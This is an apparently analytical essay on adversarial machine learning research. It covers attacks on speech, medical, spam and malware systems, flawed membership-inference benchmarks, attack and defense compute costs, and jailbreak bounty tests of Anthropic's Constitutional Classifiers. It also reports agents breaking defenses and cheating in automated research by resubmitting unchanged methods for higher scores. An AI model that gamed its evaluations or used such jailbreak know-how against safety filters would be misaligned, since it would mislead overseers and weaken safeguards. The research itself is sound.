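### The steps of a new-domain attack paper

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took a method they had developed for images and used it on speech recognition. Their paper is better than most of its kind, but it follows the usual four steps:

1. Choose a task and a model. They attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that turns recordings into text. They assumed that the attacker had its weights.
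2. Define the allowed change. They adapted the usual limit for images, and measured the loudest point of the added noise against the loudest point of the recording.
3. Adapt a known search method. They looked for the quietest noise that would make DeepSpeech produce a phrase of their choosing.
4. Report a success rate. They took 100 recordings, chose ten wrong phrases for each, and succeeded every time.

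The search in the third step can be written as

minimize |δ|² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

Here x is the recording, δ the added noise and t the phrase the attacker wants. The function ℓ measures how far the network is from transcribing t, and c sets how much that matters compared with keeping the noise small. Whenever the search succeeds, the attacker lowers the limit τ and searches again, until the search fails. On average the noise was 31 decibels below the recording, so its peak was about 3% as high. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

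The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that researchers like this kind of work because a short equation defines the problem and they need no knowledge of the domain. This describes the template well, since replacing the input x with an X-ray and the target t with a diagnosis produces most of another paper. It is too simple a description for attacks on speech, as the details below show.

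Each step also gives the author a choice that affects how impressive the result looks. A model with public weights is easier to attack than a commercial one. An attack is also more likely to succeed with a looser limit on how much the input can change, or if any wrong answer counts as a success. Carlini and Wagner avoided counting any wrong answer, because making a system write "sentense" instead of "sentence" would do little for an attacker.

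The template works less well when the attack fails. A researcher who tries to fool a new kind of system and can't has found something surprising, but has to persuade reviewers that the system is robust and that the attack wasn't just weak. Robustness is a claim about all possible attacks, so the paper faces the same difficulties as a defense paper. Published attacks on new domains are therefore likely to be mostly successes, whatever share of attempts succeed.

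### Speech, medicine, spam and malware

Carrying an attack to a new domain teaches people the most when specialists expected it to fail. Carlini and Wagner's speech paper did well by this standard because it showed that an attacker could make a system transcribe any chosen phrase. The best earlier attack of its kind could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original, and the researchers who developed it had written that "targeted attacks seem to be much more challenging" for speech than for vision.

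Carlini and Wagner had to solve technical problems that don't arise with images. DeepSpeech first converts sound into a summary of its frequencies, and earlier researchers had found it difficult to optimize through that step. They computed the gradient through the whole system at once. They also designed a better measure of error. The standard one adds unnecessary noise by making the network more certain of letters it already has right. Theirs ignores a letter once it is correct, leaving more of the search for the difficult ones. This reduced the noise's peak from about 3% of the recording's peak to about 1.3%, although the improved attack was reliable only against a simpler method of choosing the final text.

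Other parts of the same paper needed much less invention. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe clips of classical music as sentences, and wrote that this took "no technical novelty" beyond what they had already done. They also fed their recordings directly into the program and did not test whether the attack would still work when played through a loudspeaker.

In the same month, *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) presented "a first of its kind demonstration" of an attack on a speech classification model. The attack succeeded 87% of the time without access to the model's weights. Whether an attack counts as the first of its kind depends a good deal on how narrowly researchers define the category. Both papers could claim to be first because one dealt with transcription and the other with classification, and because they assumed different attackers, even though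 other researchers had already hidden commands for voice assistants in strange noises.

The 2018 paper had borrowed its limit on noise from image research. Qin, Carlini and colleagues replaced this with a limit based on hearing in a second paper, *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). A loud sound can stop a listener from noticing a quieter one, so they placed their noise where the recording would mask it. Listeners in their study effectively couldn't hear the changes, whereas the paper reports that people could easily hear those in earlier attacks. The team also made progress toward attacks that work through the air by testing them with simulated room effects.

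Medical images are nearly the opposite case. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built classifiers to detect collapsed lungs, skin cancer and eye disease caused by diabetes. They took a standard network trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on medical images. They then attacked the classifiers with an existing method from a public software library. The attacks were highly successful, both with and without access to the weights.

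Any specialist in adversarial examples would have predicted this, because both the network and the attack were familiar. Finlayson and colleagues added an account of who might want to use such an attack. American healthcare cost about $3.3 trillion in 2016, and one estimate put fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors already choose billing codes to get the largest payment. If insurers began requiring software to confirm diagnoses, a doctor who could alter an image unnoticed would have a new way to cheat. Hospitals are also slow to fix their software. In 2013, most still used a system of disease codes from 1978.

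Specialists would have been less likely to predict Ma and colleagues' later finding that medical images were significantly more vulnerable than ordinary photographs, which *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) recounts. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma and colleagues suggested that the fine detail in medical images makes a network more sensitive to small changes, and that networks designed for everyday photographs may be too large for medical tasks. They also examined how easily the attacks could be detected. These questions came from studying how the new domain differs from the old one, which the first demonstration had not needed to do. By 2025, researchers had applied the template to medical questionnaire systems.

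Long before the adversarial panda image, specialists knew that spam filters could be fooled. Spammers misspelled words that filters associate with spam, or added "good words" that often appear in ordinary email. Adapting image attacks to text was still a new technical problem, because a word can't be changed by a small percentage, as a pixel's value can. An attacker on a text classifier has to choose among whole words or characters and check that the message still makes sense.

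Malware has a similar history. An attacker can rewrite the program in any way that leaves it working, which allows much larger changes than image researchers usually consider. In one well-known case, researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and found that it kept a list of features that marked a file as safe. Adding text with those features to malicious files made the product treat them as harmless. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call this a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters, which other researchers had described in 2005. The company that built the product evidently had not predicted the attack, though a spam specialist would have.

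### Membership inference on language models

Researchers first studied membership inference, the search for records that were in a model's training data, on smaller models such as image classifiers. They then applied it to language models, where the record is usually a short passage of text. A reliable method would help find privacy leaks and settle copyright disputes, and could show whether a model was trained on the questions used to test its abilities.

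The simplest method uses the probability that a language model gives to each successive word (or part of a word). Training raises these probabilities for the texts in the training data. For a passage of n words, the attacker computes

score = (1/n) · Σ log p(word k | the words before it)

and guesses that the passage was in the training data if the score is high enough. This doesn't work perfectly, because a model can also find a passage easy to predict when the passage is simply ordinary. Newer methods try to correct for that. One of them, by Shi and colleagues, looks only at the words the model found least likely.

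A common measure of an attack's success is the AUC, the chance that a random passage from the training data (a "member") gets a higher score than a random passage from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. To make the test fair, researchers take one collection of records, train the model on a random part of it, and see whether the attack can tell that part from the rest. Because the split is random, the only systematic difference between the two groups is that the model has seen one of them.

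Training a large language model to run this test costs too much, so researchers began building test sets for models that companies had already released. Shi and colleagues built one called WikiMIA. Its members are passages from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members come from pages about events after the start of 2023. Their method reached an AUC of 0.74 on this set with a LLaMA model, and 0.88 on a similar set of book passages with GPT-3.

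Anyone can sort much of WikiMIA into passages that were in the training data and passages that weren't, without using a language model. A passage that mentions 2023 can't have been in the training data of a model finished earlier. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on word counts alone, without using the language model, and it got an AUC of 0.99. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". On the book passages it got 0.94, partly because the two groups formatted contractions such as "didn't" differently.

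Meeus and colleagues found the same fault in test sets that some of them had built for an earlier paper. They had tried to avoid it by choosing old books with similar original publication dates in both groups. But the members and non-members had gone online at different times, and Project Gutenberg, which hosts them, had changed its standard opening and closing text. The word counts separated the groups almost perfectly. After the team removed the first and last tenth of every book, the AUC was still 0.89, higher than the 0.86 that the earlier paper's attack had reached on books.

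Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached the same conclusion independently. They compared the best published attack on each of eight test sets with "blind" methods that never use the model:

| Test set | Measure | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found with 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
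| Gutenberg books | Members found with 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Captions of web images | Members found with 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, all earlier months against one month | Members found with 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, two neighboring months | Members found with 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Book passages | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Research papers before July 2020 against August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
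| Wikipedia, before March 2020 against after August 2023 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |

By the WikiMIA row, in a test with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the best attack would identify 432 members and wrongly flag 50 non-members. The blind method would identify 947 members with the same number of false positives. Even a program that only looked for the latest date in each passage would identify 523.

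Some of the differences were much subtler than dates. Meeus and colleagues had taken the set's members from February 2023 and its non-members from March to remove the gap in time. Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a tag used for submissions to a vision conference with a March deadline.

Three of the blind methods' wins are narrow enough to call ties. Das and colleagues also had to rebuild the test sets that weren't public, so those comparisons are approximate. On the book passages, part of the blind method's success came from recognizing particular authors. When no author appeared in both its training and its test data, its AUC fell to 0.803, below the published attack's 0.880. But if a method can even tie an attack without using the model, the attack's good score doesn't show that it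 extracts any information from the model.

A bad test doesn't prove that the attacks fail, either, so Meeus and colleagues ran them on Pythia, an open language model whose developers had set aside a random sample of text before training. On data directly from this split, the word-count classifier did little better than guessing, as it should. The team used a version of the data from which other researchers had removed held-out passages that largely repeated the training text. For computer code, that removal had made the two groups easy to tell apart, so the team left code out. None of the attacks did significantly better than guessing, including the five from 2024 that had supposedly improved on the older ones.

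Even this result could be too pessimistic about the attacks, because web text is so repetitive. In Pythia's data, on average about a third of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia passages also appeared in the training data, and for computer code it was as much as 77%, so the model has in a sense already been trained on part of these "non-members". Removing more of the repeated text doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining passages are unusual enough for word counts to pick them out. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives this blurred boundary between members and non-members as one explanation for the attacks' poor performance. The other is that a model trained only once on each of a huge number of texts may retain little trace of any one of them. Better attacks might help with a faint trace, but they wouldn't settle whether a text that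 partly repeats the training data should count as a non-member.

That paper warned about differences between members and non-members in February 2024, but new attacks with the same fault were still appearing in September. Each offered a new way of scoring a passage, which most reviewers would count as novel, and readers couldn't easily spot the problem with the data without running a separate test. When researchers applied membership inference to language models, they kept the idea of the attack but dropped the random split that had made earlier results trustworthy. The fault also affected research on defenses, because other researchers used the same test sets to judge whether particular techniques stop a model from leaking its training data.

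*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can measure how well any membership inference attack works in practice, including future ones, without a proper sample of non-members. This is a serious obstacle for an author who wants to prove that a company trained on a particular book, since the author can't go back and create a random set of similar books that the company left out.

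Researchers who only want to compare attacks can use an easier method from *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which relies on models whose developers saved copies partway through training. Text that the model had processed when a copy was saved counts as a member, and text that it processed only later counts as a non-member. Both come from the same distribution, so word counts shouldn't separate them. *CheckMIABench* tests about half a dozen published attacks this way, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method requires no extra training, only a model with public training data and saved copies, so researchers now have little excuse for using test sets like WikiMIA.

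### Whether anyone would use the attack

An attack can work exactly as described and still be something no real attacker would do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made the best-known version of this criticism in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They mainly targeted defense papers, more than fifty of which used roughly the same rules, where the attacker receives a random image and may change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep changes unnoticeable to people, and didn't find a convincing one.

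Many papers mentioned attackers who alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that it is much easier to knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Neither requires any knowledge of machine learning, and both work in every kind of weather. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to evade software that detects copyrighted video has no reason to make the changes to the video invisible, because the viewers know what they are watching and don't mind if the picture is cropped or filmed from a television.

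They also described an attacker who submits unaltered images until the system gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they lower accuracy on such images. In another test, they drew a randomly placed line across handwritten digits. The best defense then available against small changes to these digits usually failed within about six tries.

The criticism also applies to attacks in new domains when they take their rules from image research. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware writers would start from a random malicious program and change only a few of its features. They didn't object to older research on spam and malware that began with what attackers actually did. In one such study, researchers noticed that spammers were misspelling words and built a filter to handle the misspellings.

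Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of it, arguing that security depends less on how often a system fails on ordinary images than on whether an attacker can easily find a failure, repeat it and use it on other systems. Small changes found with a gradient often have all three properties. Goodfellow also thought that studying them could be useful basic research even without a realistic attacker. The original 2014 work had treated small changes as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder ones, but by 2018 that hadn't happened.

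In 2024, Eykholt and colleagues made a similar complaint, but about attacks. They noted that most major security conferences include at least a few domain-specific attacks, and examined one from USENIX Security 2023 in detail. In that paper, a hospital employee wants to read a patient's record without authorization. The hospital's software looks for unusual access, so the employee hides the improper request among others chosen to make it look normal.

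To plan this attack, the employee needs to know in detail how the detection software works, which a doctor or nurse normally wouldn't. They also need to know which records other people have been opening. The attack did fairly well when the employee knew 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. This is probably too low, since one patient can generate several requests and the doctor may notice what colleagues are doing, but a better estimate would be unlikely to close such a large gap. An IT employee might have enough access, but could then simply bypass the software. Eykholt and colleagues chose the paper as a typical example and didn't measure how many other papers have the same problem.

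Raff and colleagues make a similar argument about medicine and malware. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers can change the written diagnosis, which is easier than working out how to alter a scan. Malware writers can scramble a file's contents with widely available tools, so they rarely need to attack a machine learning model directly.

They also calculate when a robust model is worth having. Suppose an attack always fools an ordinary model and never fools the robust one, beyond the robust model's usual error rate. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is worthwhile only when

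z < p · A

where z is the accuracy it gives up, p the share of inputs that come from attackers and A the ordinary model's accuracy. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model can give up less than one percentage point. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about costs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation allows a loss of almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a criminal obtains a loan and moves the money abroad.

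Whether an attack matters depends on facts about the domain, and a paper that establishes those facts can be valuable even if its technique is old. Finlayson and colleagues established some of them for medicine. One objection was that a dishonest doctor could submit another patient's scan instead of altering one. They replied that X-rays, retinal images and photographs of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer could compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered image would still pass that check.

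Their scenario is also less vulnerable to Raff and colleagues' objection than it might seem. A doctor who bills an insurer already controls the images, so they don't need to break into anything. Changing the written diagnosis wouldn't help if the insurer's software examines the image itself. But insurers weren't yet using such software when Finlayson and colleagues wrote, so the threat depended on a forecast.

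People were already using Cylance's product to protect their computers, so no forecast was needed to show that an attack on it mattered. The researchers who fooled the product told the company, which then changed the software. Raff and colleagues doubt that most companies need robust models, but they make an exception for Cylance because anyone could buy the product and study how it worked. The idea behind the attack was more than ten years old, so reviewers looking for a new technique might have rejected the work.

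## What attack and defense experiments cost

The last premise of the usual explanation is that attack experiments take fewer resources than defense experiments. For image classifiers, a basic attack takes roughly a thousandth of the computing needed to train a robust network. But with faster training methods, most research groups can now train small robust networks, and people's time and access to the model often matter more than computing. Attacking a good defense also takes a lot of both.

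### Counting passes through the network

To compute a gradient, a researcher runs an image forward through the network to get its error, then works backward from the error to the pixels or the weights. Call this one pass. An attack that takes 100 gradient steps on each of 1,000 test images needs

1,000 × 100 = 100,000 passes

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses 50,000 images and might go through them all 200 times (200 "epochs"). If the training attack takes ten steps, each image needs ten passes to build the altered version and one more to update the weights:

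50,000 × 200 × (10 + 1) = 110,000,000 passes

Training the defended network takes 110 million passes, 1,100 times as many as the attack needs. The defense accounts for only a factor of 11, because ordinary training for 200 epochs already takes 10 million passes. The attacker avoids this training by using a network somebody else has trained. Researchers who study poisoning can't avoid it, since they have to train a network on the tampered data to see whether the attack works. A defender who adds a filter to an existing network may not need to train anything.

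The ratio is also based on a fairly light attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested their networks with 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that comes to 5 million passes, which would cut the ratio to 22.

Published training times fit the pass count fairly well. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes, or about 90 hours, for adversarial training with a seven-step attack. That is 6.9 times as long, while the pass count predicts eight. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the multiplier for ten-step training at nine, while the count predicts 11. The count is probably a little high because a pass that only computes gradients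 for the pixels skips some of the work of updating the weights. Still, if training takes 90 hours, an attack with 1/1,100 as many passes takes about five minutes.

The difference used to keep many groups from doing research on larger images. Shafahi and colleagues mention one team that used 128 GPUs, the processors that run most machine learning, for adversarial training on ImageNet.

### Faster training and the price of a record

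Shafahi and colleagues removed most of the extra training time. They used the same backward pass to update the weights and to compute the gradient for the pixels. They trained on each small batch of images several times in a row, altering the images a little further each time, and reduced the number of epochs to compensate. Training took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training, and the network was about as robust as one trained with the seven-step attack.

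Wong and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method, which researchers had dismissed as too weak for training, worked if each attack began at a random point within the limit instead of at the original image. They reached 45% robust accuracy at the 8/255 limit in six minutes, compared with a published time of 80 hours for multi-step training.

Most of that saving came from techniques that speed up the training of any network, such as less precise arithmetic. Wong and colleagues also applied these to the older methods:

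| Attack used in training | Original time | Time with general speed-ups | Robust accuracy with speed-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps | 4,966 minutes | 69 minutes | 50.7% |
| Shafahi and colleagues' "free" method | 785 minutes | 21 minutes | 46.2% |
| One step from a random start | None | 12 minutes | 46.1% |

With the same speed-ups, the one-step method is less than six times as fast as the seven-step method, and the network it trains is more than four points less robust. The one-step method can also fail completely. When Wong and colleagues increased the step size from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly but robust accuracy fell to zero. They call this "catastrophic overfitting" because the network learns to resist only the restricted attack it sees in training.

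In 2026, adversarial training at this scale is routine. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports that a standard run takes about 1 hour and 22 minutes on one GPU with a fairly small network. In *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), one of the fast methods reaches 48.64% robust accuracy in about half an hour. Another fast method takes ten hours on a set of larger images and reaches only 17.87%. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) describes how to reduce computation further by attacking only the most informative images in each batch. If a tenth of the images are enough, the computation needed to generate attacks falls by about 90%.

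Setting a record takes much more computing. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10, then the best result, by training on 300 million artificial images. Training on each image only once, at 11 passes per image, would take 3.3 billion passes, as many as 33,000 of the basic attacks above. They estimate that matching human performance (about 90%) with current methods would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had already found that extra computing improves robust accuracy less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

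The compute a defense paper needs depends a good deal on what reviewers want. A small group can test a new idea against standard adversarial training on one GPU, but it can't compete for first place on a leaderboard. Attack researchers, however, can download the leading network and test it within days.

### Accuracy, repeated runs and adaptive tests

A defense paper needs far more than one training run. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, seven-step adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.0% to 87.3%, which means about two and a half times as many errors. Researchers who want to limit this loss have to try different settings, each of which requires another run. Suppose they try five settings on three datasets and run each combination three times to account for random variation. Those 45 runs take about 62 hours on one GPU at 1 hour and 22 minutes each, but would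 have taken more than five months at 90 hours each.

Language models require more computing. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports using about 800 GPU-hours for the whole project, even though it aimed to reduce the computing that adversarial training needs. Certified defenses for images need additional computing for the proofs. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), training takes between an hour and a day on part of one GPU. The researchers then attack every image the network classifies correctly, and try increasingly powerful proof methods on the images where the attack fails.

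Defenses for AI agents need tests of both security and usefulness. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tests three language models, each with no defense and with each of three defenses, on 97 multi-step tasks and 350 shorter examples. Running every combination once takes 5,364 trials. The 350 examples include 61 harmless ones, because a defense that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Showing that one of these agents is vulnerable may take only a few of those trials.

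The work required for adaptive testing is the hardest to predict, because researchers don't know in advance how strong an attack they need. *APEX* (2026), a defense for agents, tried an automated adaptive attack on one set of tasks and found that it did little better than the standard attacks. The paper left the result out because the attack put too little pressure on the defense. That was honest, but the experiment showed almost nothing about security, and learning more would require a better attack. A competing defense in the comparison let fewer attacks through under adaptive attack, largely because it also refused more legitimate work.

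Zhang cites work by Horváth and colleagues on hardware attacks that copy neural networks by measuring physical signals from the chips that run them. Researchers can do this in a laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment. Protecting the network may require a new chip design, which a university group could propose but would struggle to build and maintain.

### Models that outsiders can't retrain

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a commercial language model and publish its failures. Outsiders usually can't change the model's weights or see its internal calculations, so they can't test a defense that depends on either. They can put their own filter around the public interface or work with an open model, whose weights are public. But a defense that works on a small open model may not work on the much larger systems most people use.

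This gives attack authors an advantage that has little to do with computing costs, and companies' secrecy about their own defenses adds to it.

Closed models cause problems for attackers too. They hide the gradient, and Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update them without announcing it. An attack may stop working before anyone can reproduce it, and an outsider testing a filter may not know whether the filter or a model update changed the results.

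### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for one of its defenses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one that checks the user's prompt and one that checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway. The team wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content and used language models to generate training examples from those rules. The filters were meant to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get a model to answer most questions on a dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons, in detail.

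To test a prototype, the company invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, more than two years of full-time work for one person. Because the logs were imprecise, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but a programming error had let some text through after the filter flagged it.

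The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. The team then trained a more practical version, which refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, while the model alone blocked 14%. The thousands of hours of human testing were on the prototype, so they don't directly show how secure the practical version was.

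*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to the older filters. Attackers had got past those by disguising content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful by itself, so the new filter reads the two together. This takes more compute, so the team added lighter first checks that pass only suspicious conversations to the main filter. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

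| System | Running cost (older filters = 100) | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer read together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| With a cheap first filter | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Running cost fell more than 40-fold from the second system to the last, but the improvement in security is less certain. If the final system had been no more secure than the older filters, testers would have been expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. They would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance, assuming that queries are independent. Even 1,736 hours of testing were too few to show with much confidence that the final system was more secure. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal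 jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Much of the saving in computation depended on access to the model's internals. The first check in the final system is a "linear probe", which multiplies numbers the model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations per word or part of a word, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. An outside researcher could build the separate filter for a commercial model, but not the probe, because the probe uses the model's internal numbers.

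### Cheap defenses and expensive attacks

Some defenses take almost no work to propose. A filter that rounds pixel values takes a few lines of code, and a defense that adds a warning to a language model's prompt takes a sentence. Researchers can try either on an existing model in an afternoon. Careful testing would take much more work, but researchers have often published without an adequate test, as they did with the thirteen broken image defenses.

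Weak defenses also tend to be quick to break. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a Cognitive Revolution interview, Carlini recalled breaking a defense published at IEEE S&P, probably Sabre, in "an hour or 2". A beginner would have taken longer, but Carlini knew many earlier failures and only had to work out which one this defense resembled. Carlini's students had to do much more work to break a different kind of defense, meant to stop people from retraining an open model for harmful purposes. The general lessons from image classifiers still applied, but many of the techniques had to be new.

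Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much longer a stronger defense takes to break. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for the older filters, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. They found only one for the newer system, and it took 100 hours.

These figures leave out everyone who failed. One tester found the only serious vulnerability in the final system in 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. Papers on successful attacks understate the time attacks take. A researcher deciding whether to attack such a system should consider the total as well, because a failed search is hard to publish.

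Old code also adds time and expense. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues looked for image defenses to test AI agents on and chose 211 sufficiently different papers with public code. They got the code for only 46 to run. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours of work, often because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers stress that these failures don't mean the papers were wrong. But anyone who wants to check a published defense may have to rebuild it first, and perhaps pay to train it again.

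The claim that attack experiments cost less than defense experiments is therefore most accurate when comparing a known attack on an available model with a defense that needs training and a serious test. It is least accurate when the defense is a quick filter, or when the attack targets a defense that has already survived thousands of hours of attempts to break it.

### What automation changes

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defenses. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within the usual limits. The agent succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its original level. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course.

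In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the research defenses. In the version published at ICML 2025, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 37% by combining several agents, which also broke 87% of the course exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the defenses and 79% of the exercises. These appear to be the latest published scores. They probably understate what agents can do now, because models have become much better at programming. Even in March 2025, an attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees. Agents have also begun to invent attack algorithms, and those in *Claudini* (2026) outperformed more than 30 existing ones on language models with the same computing budget.

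Authors could run the same agents on their own defense before submitting it, and reviewers could ask for the results. This would cost a few dollars and catch some of the simple errors that reviewers have missed. But an agent that breaks 37% of defenses misses many that an expert could break, so a failed attack would be fairly weak evidence that a defense is secure.

Agents can also design defenses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research and proposed and tested training methods, using about half an hour of training on one GPU per attempt. The agents reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models'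 general abilities, and the improvements carried over to a test they had never seen and to larger models.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had submitted ideas for. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

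Chen and colleagues put an agent's fees at about $4 an hour and paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's full eight hours. That $960 excludes GPU costs. In an earlier study, Anthropic spent about $22 per agent-hour including model training, and at that rate the same work would cost $5,280.

So automation can make both attacks and defenses much cheaper to produce, but defenses are still harder to check. A program can check an agent's claim to have broken an image classifier by counting the classifier's mistakes, but it can test a claim that a language model resists jailbreaks only against the attacks it has. Chen and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak during the search, then a separate test and simulated conversations of up to five turns. These are good checks against tuning a model to one benchmark,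 but they aren't adaptive attacks on the finished defense. Nasr and colleagues showed that adaptive attacks can make a large difference.

Automated searches also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they acknowledge that an agent trying harder to escape detection could manipulate the tests. Their approach may also be slower for faults that appear only after days of work, because each trial would take much longer than half an hour.

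Cheaper attacks may not reduce the total cost of testing a defense. Suppose a serious automated attack costs $100 and reviewers expect a defense to survive ten of them, for a total of $1,000. If the price falls to $10, real attackers can afford ten times as many attempts, so reviewers could reasonably ask for 100 attacks. The tests would still cost $1,000, although they would provide better evidence. Someone who only wanted to publish a successful attack, however, could now do it for $10.

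## Whether attack-heavy publishing produced understanding or volume

Easy experiments and a steady supply of new targets can explain why researchers publish so many attack papers, but not whether anyone learns much from them. A few attack papers changed how researchers test defenses and explain the failures of neural networks. Many others reported a success rate that was hard to compare with earlier ones. Defense papers have a similarly mixed record, so the many forgettable attack papers don't by themselves show that researchers would have learned more from a different mix of attack and defense papers.

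### A test for understanding

A result can be correct, new and widely cited without helping anyone understand why machine learning systems fail. It adds to understanding if it does at least one of these things:

- It explains why a failure happens, in a way that an experiment could contradict.
- It correctly predicts failures in systems nobody has tested yet.
- It shows that something specialists believed is false.
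- It improves how people build or evaluate systems.

Suppose a new attack fools an undefended image classifier 98% of the time, and the best earlier attack succeeded 96% of the time. Specialists already knew the classifier was vulnerable, so the paper meets none of these conditions unless it also explains what was different about the extra 2%. The attack on Cylance's antivirus product used an old idea, but it meets at least one condition because it led the company to change its software. The attack on a car's brakes that Sethumadhavan and Tang describe does too, because they credit it with improving security in newer cars.

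The last condition requires an improvement because researchers can also adopt a bad method. WikiMIA changed how people tested membership inference on language models, but attacks that scored well on it did no better than guessing on a fairer test.

### What one broken system can show

*The Research Value of Publishing Attacks* (Basin and Capkun, 2012) argues that security research can improve if people share what they learn from attacks more effectively. By that standard, the useful part of an attack paper is the lesson, and a paper that reports only a success rate leaves readers to work the lesson out.

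In *Attack papers are case studies*, Spring (2018) defines a case study as a scientific report on a specific occurrence, usually one that the researcher observed without intervening. Spring doesn't mean the label as an insult, since astronomy and the theory of evolution both grew out of individual cases. One case is good evidence that something can happen, but poor evidence of how often it happens.

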